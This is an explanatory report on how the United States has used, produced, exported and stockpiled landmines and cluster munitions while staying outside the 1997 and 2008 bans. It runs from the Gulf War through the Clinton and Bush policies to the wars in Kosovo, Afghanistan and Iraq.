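# United States practice under the landmine and cluster munition bans it never joined

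## The weapons, the two treaties and what counts as restraint

The United States belongs to neither of the treaties that ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for shells, rockets, missiles and bombs that release many small explosives over an area. Republican and Democratic administrations stayed out of the treaties and kept stocks of both weapons, but for long periods they did much of what the treaties require. There is no record of American forces using antipersonnel mines on a large scale since the Gulf War of 1991. Mina Nur Basmaci and John Ramming Chappell write in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that the United States neither bought nor fired cluster munitions for almost two decades, apart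 from one reported strike in Yemen in 2009. From 2023 the United States moved away from this practice by sending both weapons to Ukraine, ordering new cluster shells from an Israeli state-owned company and lifting earlier limits on its own use of mines.

### How the weapons work

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off, usually by stepping on a pressure plate under a thin layer of soil or catching a wire across a path. A farmer can set it off as easily as an enemy soldier. Mines with mechanical triggers are called persistent because they need no power and can stay live for decades after a war. A non-persistent mine has an electronic fuze with a timer and a battery. The timer blows the mine up after a set period, and if the timer fails, the battery runs out and the mine stops working. The National (2026) reported that Landmine Monitor, the annual survey by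 the campaign against these weapons, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians.

Soldiers lay traditional mines by hand, one at a time. In a scatterable system, an aircraft, shell, rocket or missile carries the mines to the target and ejects them. They lie on the surface and become live soon after landing. A commander can use them to close a road far behind enemy lines in minutes, but nobody is there to fence the area, and the records show the rough outline of the minefield rather than the position of each mine. The American Gator is a scatterable system dropped by aircraft, with both antivehicle and antipersonnel mines.

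The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, sets an international standard for scatterable antipersonnel mines. No more than 10 percent of live mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. These are design requirements and do not show how the mines perform in the field. A clearance team that finds an unexploded mine cannot safely tell by eye whether its battery is flat.

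A cluster munition is a container that opens, typically in the air, and releases submunitions, or bomblets, which are meant to explode when they land. Human Rights Watch (2026), a founding member of the coalition that campaigns against the weapon, says the submunitions cover too wide an area for an attacker to separate soldiers from nearby civilians. It adds that many fail to explode at first and go on killing civilians for years, as mines do. The group reported at least 1,063 casualties worldwide for 2025.

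The dud rate is the share of submunitions that fail to explode. Basmaci and Chappell, who work for an advocacy group, the Center for Civilians in Conflict, put it at 2 to 40 percent, depending on the system and the conditions. At those rates, a strike that releases 10,000 submunitions leaves between 200 and 4,000 duds. American export law sets the limit at 1 percent, and much of the later argument in Washington was about whether a given shell could meet it. But a limit on the rate does not limit the total number of duds. A bombardment of 100,000 submunitions at 1 percent leaves 1,000 duds, as many as a strike of 10,000 at 10 percent. A rate measured on a test range also may not hold in mud or forest.

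### What each treaty bans and leaves out

The *Mine Ban Treaty* (1997), also known as the Ottawa Convention, and the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) have nearly identical first articles. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer it, or to assist anyone else in doing so. Neither treaty permits reservations, which would let a state join but exempt itself from a clause. A member can leave either treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The main terms of Amended Protocol II show that it is a different kind of agreement.

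| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Amended Protocol II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | September 1997 | May 2008 | May 1996 |
| Use | Never | Never | Lawful within limits |
| Existing stocks | Destroy within four years | Destroy within eight years | No duty to destroy |
| Contaminated land | Clear within ten years | Clear within ten years | Clear or maintain safely once fighting ends |
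| Parties | 162 | 112 | 106 |
| United States | Outside | Outside | Party; consented in 1999 |

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This excludes mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even if they carry an anti-handling device, a second trigger that fires when someone tampers with the mine. The treaty therefore allows some mines that a person can set off. But it defines an anti-handling device as one that reacts to tampering or other intentional disturbance, so an antivehicle mine that explodes when a passer-by brushes against it is harder to defend under that definition.

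The same definition excludes the Claymore in its ordinary use. The Claymore is a directional charge that stands above the ground and throws steel balls towards the enemy when a soldier fires it by wire or remote control. Because the soldier triggers it rather than the victim, it isn't a mine under the treaty. A Claymore with a tripwire is a mine, and members may not use it. Amended Protocol II, however, permits victim-triggered charges of this type outside a fenced area for up to 72 hours, if they stay close to the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away.

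The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with few submunitions only if they meet all five of its conditions. The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The XM1208 artillery shell that the Pentagon ordered in 2025 contains nine submunitions, but Basmaci and Chappell still class it as a cluster munition. They describe submunitions that burst into tungsten fragments, unlike a weapon that detects and engages a single vehicle.

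The convention also states that it does not apply to mines. A bomb that opens in the air and scatters antivehicle mines is therefore outside the convention, even though it behaves much like a cluster bomb. It is also outside the Mine Ban Treaty, because its mines are for vehicles. Gator with a purely antivehicle load is one example. Of the three agreements, only Amended Protocol II covers it, and the protocol requires scatterable antivehicle mines to have self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

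The protocol is stricter for antipersonnel mines. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty, and *CCW Amended Protocol II*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes it as regulating mines without banning them. Because states could not agree on a total ban in that forum, the Mine Ban Treaty was negotiated separately. The protocol forbids antipersonnel mines that common detectors cannot find, and requires a signal equal to that of eight grams of iron. It allows persistent mines only inside a marked area monitored by soldiers and protected by a fence or similar barrier. A party may transfer mines only to states or their authorised agencies, and antipersonnel mines only to states bound by the protocol or that agree to apply it. Ukraine has been a party since 1999, so that last condition did not prevent American deliveries.

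The protocol defines an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by the presence of a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross opposed the word "primarily", fearing that a state could claim some other main purpose for what was plainly an antipersonnel mine. Belgium, Canada, Israel and several other states declared that they read the word only as a safeguard for antivehicle mines with anti-handling devices. The Mine Ban Treaty dropped the word from its definition.

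The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 parties in November 2026. The newest is Lebanon, which joined on 1 May, with effect from 1 November, according to the United Nations' notice *Lebanon* (2026). *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), an AFP report on the French site Boursorama, lists the Marshall Islands and Tonga as the other recent arrivals and counts 35 states outside the treaty, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Five European states left in 2025 and 2026, the first to do so.

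Human Rights Watch lists 112 states parties to the cluster munition convention and 12 signatories, and its figure of 124 members combines the two. A signatory has signed but not ratified, so the convention does not yet fully bind it. Lithuania was a party until March 2025, when it became the first state to complete a withdrawal.

### What a state outside the treaties owes

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and the United States has signed neither ban. It therefore does not have even a signatory's lighter duty to avoid defeating the purpose of a treaty it has yet to ratify. As far as the two conventions go, it may lawfully keep, make and sell these weapons. But it did consent to the limits on mine use in Amended Protocol II on 24 May 1999, according to the United Nations' status list for the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. China,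 India, Israel and Russia are on the same list, so the main military powers outside the mine ban all accept at least these limits.

The general law of war also applies. Basmaci and Chappell stress two of its principles. Distinction requires an attacker to direct fire at military targets and not at civilians, and proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. They cite Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, but they also treat distinction as customary law, which applies regardless of ratification. They argue from these principles that cluster munitions are very hard to use lawfully in populated areas. Their argument concerns particular attacks, so it does not make possession unlawful or rule out every strike on troops in open country.

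The United States also faces pressure from its allies. The Convention on Cluster Munitions requires its members to do their best to discourage non-members from using the weapon. It also lets members fight alongside non-members, which is clearly useful to NATO. Members may not expressly request the use of cluster munitions when they alone control the choice of munition.

Some supporters of the bans go further and argue that a norm most states accept can bind states that never joined the treaties. Legally, this is a claim about customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. The argument applies poorly to the United States, because a state that objects openly and consistently while a custom is forming can stay outside it. The United States publicly declined both treaties, as did other large military powers.

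The claim also has a social form, based on stigma. Stigma here means disapproval of the weapon itself that discourages its use, manufacture or sale, whatever the law says. A manufacturer may lose investors, for example, or an ally may object to shells crossing its territory. Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), a humanitarian mine-clearance organisation, credited the treaty with a stigma "reaching far beyond States Parties alone" in its statement to the *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). The *Universalization* page of the treaty's own website likewise attributes a dramatic fall in mine use partly to outsiders' acceptance of the treaty's provisions. The organisations behind both statements exist to promote or carry out the treaty's aims, and neither statement separates stigma from other reasons a general might have for not using mines, such as the danger to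 his own advancing troops.

### Restraint, practice by practice

Restraint here means not doing something a state is legally free and materially able to do, whatever the reason. American troops show restraint when they leave lawful, self-destructing mines in storage during a war, but not when they refrain from laying undetectable mines, because Amended Protocol II prohibits those. The definition also includes weak cases. An army that fights no ground war for ten years has little occasion to lay mines, so little can be inferred from its not laying them in those years.

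The American record covers five practices: use, production, transfer, stockpiling and help to others. Production here includes buying from a foreign maker, because either way the state acquires weapons for its own forces. Transfer is the export, sale or gift of the weapon to another state. Help to others is assistance other than transfer, such as training a foreign army to fire the weapon or moving another state's shells to the front. The United States has also given more than $2.8 billion for clearance since 1993, according to Basmaci and Chappell, but that money repairs harm from these weapons and doesn't count as any of the five practices.

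These practices differ too much to be judged together. In the years when American forces fired almost no cluster munitions and the Pentagon bought none, the Pentagon kept its old stocks, and the government later gave some of them away. Use in those years came close to complying with the treaty, but stockpiling never did. Different people also control each practice. Commanders and presidents decide on use, Congress can restrict exports by statute, as it did with the 1 percent rule, and a company can stop making a product for its own reasons.

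The evidence is uneven too. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must report their stocks every year by type and quantity. The United States has no such duty, so outsiders depend on what its government chooses to disclose. The order for the XM1208 shell dates from September 2025, but no public report of it appeared until February 2026. Use leaves physical evidence, but this can be hard to interpret. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Landmine Monitor's finding that American forces "may have used" Gator antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. Even if researchers confirm this, neither ban covers those mines.

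Announcements also need to be separated from practice. When a president lifts a limit on mines, commanders are allowed to do more, but they won't necessarily use any mines. An announced limit may describe only what the army had already stopped doing.

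## 1991 to 1997: an export ban, a call for elimination and a refusal to sign

In the Gulf War of early 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and American forces scattered 117,634 mines. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, lists 27,967 antipersonnel and 89,667 antivehicle mines. Aircraft dropped more than 99 percent of the total in Gator bombs, which held both kinds. The Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, the mine ban campaign's profile of the United States, takes its total from the GAO study but counts all the mines as antipersonnel.

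### Mines in the Gulf War

Pilots dropped Gator mines on Al Jaber airbase in occupied Kuwait, along the flanks of American units, and around bridges and culverts where Iraq might hide Scud missile launchers. The Marines fired another 864 mines from artillery to strengthen a defensive position. The Army did not confirm using any mines, though it was unsure about two minefields. American troops took more than 200,000 persistent antipersonnel mines to the region. Policy and war plans allowed them to lay these mines, but they reported laying none.

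When GAO asked the Pentagon what the mines had achieved, the services could produce no record of an Iraqi soldier killed, a vehicle destroyed or a movement blocked. This doesn't prove the mines were useless, because many wartime records no longer existed, and a minefield that makes an enemy turn back leaves little evidence. The White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997) had earlier credited Gator with allowing the Army's VII Corps to protect its flanks and concentrate its forces for the main attack. GAO confirmed that Gators had lain along American flanks, but found no evidence that they had hindered Iraqi troops.

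The services attributed 81 of the 1,364 American casualties in the war, or 6 percent, to mines. They traced 35 of these to Iraqi mines and could not identify the mine in the other 46. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) had put the share at 34 percent, which the service records do not support. The same records show that unexploded submunitions from American cluster munitions caused 80 casualties among American troops, including 22 deaths, while mines killed 12.

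GAO also questioned how reliably the self-destructing mines had worked. The Pentagon claimed that only one in 10,000 failed to self-destruct, which would have left about 12 mines, live or dead, on the ground. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of Kuwait reported finding 1,977. That count is flawed, since it includes 746 antivehicle mines of one type, and the Marines reported firing only 432 of that type. The Pentagon complained of "factual inaccuracies" in the draft study but, according to GAO, supplied no other data. If the contractor identified the mines correctly, at least 1.7 percent failed. That rate is far higher than the Pentagon claimed, but slightly lower than the 2 to 5 percent given in the Army's own field manual and well within the 10 percent that Amended Protocol II later allowed.

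The Pentagon's reports after the war help explain why so many mines stayed in storage. One joint report recorded that "commanders were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because the mines might kill their own troops. Commanders also worried about losing freedom of movement in an offensive, and they could not count on other units to mark or report where mines lay. A senior officer told GAO that one type of persistent mine had caused ten casualties in his unit during training in Germany in 1990. Leaving the persistent mines unused was restraint as defined here, since they were lawful and available. This was six years before the treaty, and the reports suggest that commanders held back in large part because of the danger to American troops.

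### The export moratorium of 1992

Congress's first step was a one-year moratorium on landmine exports, introduced by Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat from Vermont, and Representative Lane Evans, who later requested the GAO study. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law on 23 October 1992 as section 1365 of the annual defence authorisation act. According to *Landmines & Cluster Munitions*, an archived web page on Leahy's work, it was the first law any government had enacted against exporting these weapons.

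According to Human Rights Watch's *Export and Transfer of Landmines*, the State Department's regulation suspended all licences, sales and transfers of "landmines specifically designed for anti-personnel use, regardless of method of delivery". The suspension therefore covered newer self-destructing mines as well as persistent ones. A 1993 bill in Congress to extend the moratorium would also have barred the government from financing mine sales or supplying mines as foreign aid.

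Congress extended the moratorium by three years in the next defence act and then renewed it repeatedly, with expiry dates in 2000, 2003, 2008 and 2014. In January 1997 the Clinton administration declared the ban permanent as a matter of policy, but the law remained temporary, so the ban was easier to undo than "permanent" suggested. Three decades after the moratorium was passed, the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

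The ban also had gaps. Human Rights Watch notes that Congress exempted the Claymore in 1996. The government later sent 140 persistent mines to Canada for testing deminers' protective clothing, and licensed the sale of 32 canisters to Germany, each containing one antipersonnel and five antivehicle mines. Human Rights Watch presumed that such transfers were for training or research, but found no published exception in the moratorium that permitted them.

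The export ban ended a large trade. Between 1969 and 1992 the United States exported over 5.6 million antipersonnel mines to 38 countries. About 4.14 million were persistent, 80,000 were self-destructing and 1.36 million were Claymores. An earlier count of 4.4 million included 2.5 million sent to Iran, 622,000 to Cambodia and 437,000 to Thailand. The 5.6 million figure excludes direct commercial sales, and *Exposing the Source* adds that the United States is widely believed to have covertly shipped mines to rebels in Afghanistan, Angola and Nicaragua during the 1980s.

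The moratorium came five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, so neither the treaty nor the prospect of it can explain the law. The moratorium also cost little at the time. Human Rights Watch found records of at least $24.7 million in sales of scatterable antipersonnel mines to five countries between 1985 and 1992, a trivial sum for the American arms industry. The cost could have grown, because a market was opening for self-destructing mines, which sold for up to fifty times the price of persistent ones.

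Other governments followed. According to a 1993 House bill, the European Parliament called for a five-year moratorium after the American law took effect. By April 1997 more than fifty countries had said they would not export antipersonnel mines, and Human Rights Watch knew of no major export anywhere in the previous two years.

### From "eventual elimination" to a treaty deadline

On 26 September 1994 President Bill Clinton proposed to the United Nations General Assembly "a first step toward the eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines. Christopher Kirkey quotes the speech in his study of the American response to the Ottawa Process, the negotiations that led to the treaty. Clinton was the first national leader to set that goal, but he asked other governments only to agree to reduce the number and availability of the mines.

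Congress then tried to restrict American forces' own use of mines, which the export ban had not done. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs 1-Year Ban on Land Mines* reported that the Senate voted 67 to 27 in August 1995 for a one-year moratorium on use, with an exception for marked and monitored minefields along international borders. Clinton signed the measure in February 1996, and the moratorium was due to begin three years later. *Landmines*, a 1998 Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, records that the administration asked for its repeal. The moratorium never took effect.

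Clinton set out his policy on 16 May 1996. The White House's *Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1997) quotes his promise to seek a worldwide agreement "as soon as possible" to end all use. In the meantime, American forces would give up persistent antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea. They would keep the mines set aside for Korea and a small stock for training, and destroy the rest by the end of 1999. They could still use self-destructing mines. This policy began the Korea exception, for which the Pentagon set aside about one million persistent mines.

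Human Rights Watch was too harsh in dismissing the policy as little more than a restatement of existing plans. By September 1997 the United States had destroyed 1.5 million persistent mines, according to Clinton, and planned to destroy another 1.5 million. But the army had not used these mines in 1991, and some of its officers considered them obsolete and unsafe. Ten million self-destructing mines remained in the stockpile.

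The administration wanted to negotiate the worldwide agreement in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva whose members included Russia and China, two of the largest producers of antipersonnel mines. The conference decides by consensus, so any member could block progress, and it did not open negotiations. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, had proposed a faster route, inviting willing states to write a ban among themselves and sign it in Ottawa by December 1997.

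Support for the Canadian plan grew quickly. In June 1997, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels calling for a total ban by the end of the year, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Increased Expectations of a Landmines Ban* (1997). On 18 August, the United States announced that it would join the final negotiations, which were two weeks away.

### What the United States asked for in Oslo

The conference opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997 with a draft treaty that banned all antipersonnel mines without exceptions. Any change needed the support of two thirds of the participating states. Jo-Anne Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997) describes how African countries, about a third of the participants, stayed united against concessions. They included Angola and Mozambique, two of the most heavily mined countries in the world. Their opposition left the United States with almost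 no chance of winning a two-thirds majority.

The first US demand was an exception for Korea. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), Clinton argued that mines would slow a North Korean invasion until reinforcements arrived. He said North Korea had a million soldiers, some 27 miles from Seoul, facing 37,000 Americans and their South Korean allies. The mines in the demilitarised zone, he said, lay in marked fields where no civilians lived. According to a Pentagon news report distributed by DVIDS, the military's media service, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep the mines until alternatives existed or the threat had gone. Military leaders expected a longer war and significantly higher casualties without them.

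Fifteen retired commanders had already rejected this reasoning in an open letter to Clinton in April 1996. They wrote that antipersonnel mines were "not essential" given the other weapons available, and that a ban would not make American forces less safe or effective. The signers included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and James Hollingsworth, a former commander of American forces in Korea. Their experience makes the letter hard to dismiss, but they were no longer responsible for the outcome of a war. The Gulf War doesn't settle the dispute either, since an army attacking in open desert has less use for mines than one defending a short front near a capital.

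The existing minefields were also a weaker argument for an exception than Clinton implied. The Monitor notes that South Korean forces had been responsible for them since October 1991, and an American signature would not have obliged South Korea to remove them. Signing would have deprived American troops of their own stocks of mines for Korea. It would also have barred them from helping an ally to use mines, which mattered because an American general would command South Korean forces in a war.

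Many delegations objected to any exception on principle. Campaigners warned that if one country could keep mines on a dangerous border, others could ask for the same, according to Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*.

The United States also wanted to keep mixed systems such as Gator, in which antipersonnel mines stop foot soldiers from clearing a path through the antivehicle mines. Its negotiators proposed to treat an antipersonnel mine as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an antivehicle mine. Clinton considered the draft unfair because it allowed other countries' antivehicle mines with built-in anti-handling devices but not the American combination. The White House fact sheet already described the small mines in these systems as anti-handling devices, although the military services' records counted them as antipersonnel mines.

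The proposal failed because it would have reclassified the smaller mines without changing what set them off. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". A person walking through the field could still trigger one of these mines without intending to touch an antivehicle mine. Nobody could say what distance counted as "near".

There was also some evidence that antipersonnel and antivehicle mines could be separated. In August 1996 the head of Alliant Techsystems, the largest American mine contractor, told Human Rights Watch that the Pentagon had asked his company to convert Volcano, another mixed system, to antivehicle mines only. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that the Army later bought 13,000 of these mines for about $46 million. Human Rights Watch links the purchase to the moratorium on use then due to begin in 1999.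 The purchase shows that the Army was ready to accept such a system, but not that it would work as well as a mixed one.

The two sides came closest to agreement on the American demand for a delay. American negotiators proposed that the treaty should take effect only once a majority of mine producers and users had ratified it, or that states could defer some of its obligations for nine years. They argued that the Pentagon needed the time to develop alternatives. During the conference Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister, telephoned Clinton late at night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. Campaigners and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced the idea. States with mined land wanted an early ban, and a nine-year wait would have let the United States keep using mines until 2006. The final text requires members to stop using mines as soon as the treaty binds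 them, and gives them time only to destroy stocks and clear land.

The United States also sought a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked, so that its military could return to mines if the alternatives failed in a war. But this would have released a country from the ban just when it was most likely to lay mines, and most delegations wanted a rule that held in all circumstances. Under the treaty, a country at war stays bound until the fighting ends.

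American officials also asked for stronger verification, including fact-finding missions. Few states agreed, mostly because they thought intrusive inspections would cost too much, but this disagreement did not cause the break.

Australia, Germany and Spain supported some of the American demands. Other countries saw little to gain from compromise, because they expected Russia and China to stay out of even a much weaker treaty. The United States withdrew its proposals before they came to a vote. In The Spokesman-Review, Michael Leveck of the Vietnam Veterans of America, which organised the American campaign, said the administration had never offered terms other countries could accept and probably knew it. Clinton insisted that the Joint Chiefs had changed their position three times to help reach an agreement.

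On 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. He said two conditions were unmet, an adequate transition period and the mixed systems, and cited Korea mainly as a reason for needing the transition period. He also directed the Pentagon to develop alternatives that would let American forces stop using even self-destructing mines outside Korea by 2003, and to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. He appointed Jones, one of the retired commanders who had signed the letter, to advise him on this work. These targets went well beyond the policy of May 1996, but they depended on weapons that did not yet exist.

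### The end of production

The day before the refusal, Clinton told reporters that the United States "does not produce, sell or deploy these mines" except in Korea, according to a White House (1997) transcript. That was broadly true of persistent mines. But production of self-destructing mines had only recently stopped, no law or formal policy prevented it from resuming, and American forces were still allowed to use them.

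The Monitor dates the last production to 1997, but *Exposing the Source*, which it cites for the date, says that production had stopped by November 1996. Either way, American factories kept making antipersonnel mines for more than two years after Clinton called for their elimination. For the last production, the Monitor lists 450,000 mines for the ADAM artillery shell and 13,200 for Gator, at a total cost of $120 million. Human Rights Watch describes the last contracts as replacements for mines used in the Gulf War. This may explain the Gator mines, but the Marines had fired only 432 ADAM mines in that war.

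The simplest explanation for the halt in production is that the military had enough mines. Multinational Monitor reported that production had stopped because the stockpiles were full. In April 1997 the Pentagon disclosed that it held fourteen million antipersonnel mines, not counting Claymores, and it had no plans to buy more before 2004. The May 1996 policy may also have discouraged new orders.

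Campaigners nevertheless tried to make the halt permanent by putting pressure on suppliers. No American company made a complete mine. A main contractor bought parts from many firms, and workers often assembled the mines in government-owned plants. Using court documents and contract records, Human Rights Watch identified 47 companies that had supplied mines, parts or delivery systems. It wrote to each company before publishing the list in April 1997, warning that the American campaign would publicise the companies' names in an effort aimed at "stigmatizing companies involved in the production of antipersonnel mines".

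Seventeen companies renounced future involvement, seventeen declined and thirteen sent no written reply. Motorola, whose parts had gone into Gator and Volcano mines, was the first to renounce, in mid-1996. It promised to do everything reasonably possible not to knowingly sell parts for antipersonnel mines, and sent its subsidiaries a forty-page compliance guideline. The word "knowingly" mattered because many of the components were ordinary electronics also used in pagers and refrigerators.

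Alliant, which had won $336 million in mine contracts between 1985 and 1995, refused to renounce the mine trade. Its chief executive argued that the company's self-destructing mines were not responsible for the world's mine problem. General Electric, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon also declined. Human Rights Watch later counted nineteen companies that had renounced the trade in 1996 and 1997, and one more followed in 2000.

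These pledges show that public exposure could influence some companies, and Motorola acted while the last contracts were still being completed. But they don't show that exposure ended production, because most of the companies gave up work that had already ended, mines had not been a significant source of income for any of them, and the largest contractor was still willing to build more.

By the time the Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in December 1997, the United States had banned exports, stopped production and given up persistent antipersonnel mines outside Korea. The treaty therefore cannot have started this restraint. Campaigners, Leahy and his allies in Congress, and eventually the president had already acted. Full stockpiles and military doubts about the mines made several of these steps easier. The negotiations did affect the last step, since Clinton announced the targets of 2003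 and 2006 only after the Canadian deadline had forced him to accept or refuse a finished text.

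## 1998 to 2009: wars without antipersonnel mines but with cluster munitions

Eight months after refusing to sign the Mine Ban Treaty, the Clinton administration set a date for joining it. National security adviser Samuel Berger wrote to Senator Leahy on 15 May 1998 that the United States would sign by 2006 "if we succeed in identifying and fielding suitable alternatives" to its antipersonnel mines and mixed systems. According to CBS News' *Clinton Pledges Land Mine Ban*, this was the first target date the United States had set for signing.

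### A promise to join by 2006

Clinton put the promise into a classified order, Presidential Decision Directive 64, in June 1998. Human Rights Watch, in *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy*, pieced together its contents from Berger's letter and officials' public statements. The directive kept the 2003 and 2006 targets that Clinton had announced when he refused to sign the treaty. The government would now join in 2006 if alternatives had replaced the mixed systems as well. Including those systems was a change, because Clinton had left them out of the search for alternatives in September 1997.

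Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch in May 2000 that they treated 2003 as a deadline but 2006 only as an objective, and that they had no deadline for replacing the mines in mixed systems. The 2003 deadline did not apply to mixed systems, so pilots could have kept dropping Gator anywhere in the world. Because the treaty bans the antipersonnel mines in Gator, the United States could not join until it found a substitute, and Berger's letter did not define what would make one "suitable".

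Human Rights Watch thought the military was overstating what a substitute had to do. Defenders of mixed systems argued that the antipersonnel mines held up an attacker for twenty minutes, long enough for extra air strikes. That delay applied only to soldiers clearing the field on foot, and according to the Army's own manual, most breaching was done with machines or explosives. For Korea, the Pentagon relied on war games and computer simulations but never published the assumptions behind them.

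The Arms Control Association reported that Leahy agreed to support repealing the one-year moratorium on mine use, due to begin in February 1999, in return for the pledge to sign the treaty. "The real issue is not whether we stop using landmines for a year," he said, but whether the country was committed to the treaty. Congress then allowed the president to waive the moratorium. The pledge covered a longer period than the moratorium, but it was not written into law, so the next president could drop it.

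By February 1999 the United States had destroyed 3.3 million persistent antipersonnel mines, according to the U.S. State Department's *Anti-Personnel Landmines (APL)* (1999). The Army also attached metal washers to 670,000 small mines reserved for Korea to make them detectable, as Amended Protocol II requires. The search for alternatives was unfinished when Clinton left office. In a statement on 19 January 2001, he urged the next administration to take the steps needed to meet the treaty's goals, according to the Washington File's *Bush Administration Urged to Pursue Landmine Alternatives* (2001).

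### Bush's distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines

President George W. Bush's administration began a review in June 2001 and announced the result on 27 February 2004. The U.S. State Department's *New United States Policy on Landmines* (2004) said that the United States would not join the treaty because joining would mean giving up a military capability it needed. The new policy covered antivehicle as well as antipersonnel mines and distinguished between mines by how long they stayed live.

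| | Clinton, 1998 | Bush, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Sign by 2006 if alternatives are ready | Do not join |
| Persistent antipersonnel mines | Korea only, with alternatives sought by 2006 | Korea only until the end of 2010, then nowhere |
| Non-persistent antipersonnel mines | No use outside Korea after 2003, except in mixed systems | Use anywhere, with no end date |
| Persistent antivehicle mines | Not covered | Outside Korea only if the president approves; nowhere after 2010 |

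The administration also promised that within a year it would stop using mines of either kind that ordinary detectors cannot find. It raised the State Department's budget for clearance and related work by half, to $70 million a year.

The U.S. government's *Landmine Policy White Paper* (2004) explains the reasoning, arguing that "persistency, not size or weight, is what creates humanitarian risk." It compares two hypothetical minefields. The American one contains both antipersonnel and antivehicle mines, all of which self-destruct within fifteen days or deactivate when their batteries run out after ninety. The other belongs to a member of the Mine Ban Treaty and contains only antivehicle mines, but these are persistent and have anti-handling devices. Thirty years later, the American minefield would be harmless, but the other, which the treaty permits, would be as deadly as when it was laid.

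The example shows a gap in the treaty, which does not cover antivehicle mines. Persistent antivehicle mines close roads to refugees, food convoys and farmers, and the State Department cited a report that they might be blocking up to 70 percent of Angola's roads. But the United States could have joined the treaty and given up persistent antivehicle mines as well, since the treaty does not prevent members from going further. The example also leaves out anyone who walks into the American minefield in the first fifteen days.

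The argument depends on the timers and batteries working. The administration reported testing more than 67,000 mines under heat, cold, shock and damp with no failures to self-destruct. That result would support a failure rate below about one in 22,000, but only for mines in the same condition as those tested. The GAO study, published less than two years earlier, included a clearance count from Kuwait that, though flawed, is hard to reconcile with the State Department's claim that these mines had "never failed".

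Human Rights Watch, in *US* (2004), calculated that the new policy cancelled a duty to stop using about 8.4 million of the 10.4 million antipersonnel mines in the American stockpile. Most of these were ADAM artillery mines. In its *Q&A* (2004), the group found only one surviving part of the earlier policy, the export ban, which Bush could not overturn by directive because Congress had made it law. VOA, the government-funded broadcaster, also noted that Bush had dropped the 2006 goal, but found his policy stricter than Clinton's on antivehicle mines. Both descriptions are accurate, but the treaty concerns antipersonnel mines, and on those the policy was a clear retreat.

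The administration also changed what it was willing to condemn. It wrote that it was continuing "the process of stigmatizing" the use of mines against civilians by rebels, terrorists and unscrupulous governments. Campaigners wanted the weapon itself condemned, whoever laid it, but the administration condemned only certain users and persistent mines, which exempted almost all the mines American forces still planned to use.

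The government carried out the part of the policy on persistent mines. According to the Monitor, it stopped all use of them, including in Korea, from 1 January 2011 and moved its remaining stock into storage for destruction. It also made no new antipersonnel mines, although the policy called for continued development of non-persistent ones.

### Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq

While these policies changed, the United States fought three wars with both antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions available. The cluster munition counts below come from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2010), which drew most of them from field investigations by Human Rights Watch.

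| War | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions | Submunitions | Civilian deaths from cluster strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, March to June 1999 | None known | 1,765, including British and Dutch bombs | About 295,000 | 90 to 150 |
| Afghanistan, October 2001 to March 2002 | One acknowledged, in 2002 | About 1,228 | 248,056 | No total in the Monitor's profile |
| Iraq, March and April 2003 | None known | 10,782 | About 1.8 million | No total in the Monitor's profile |

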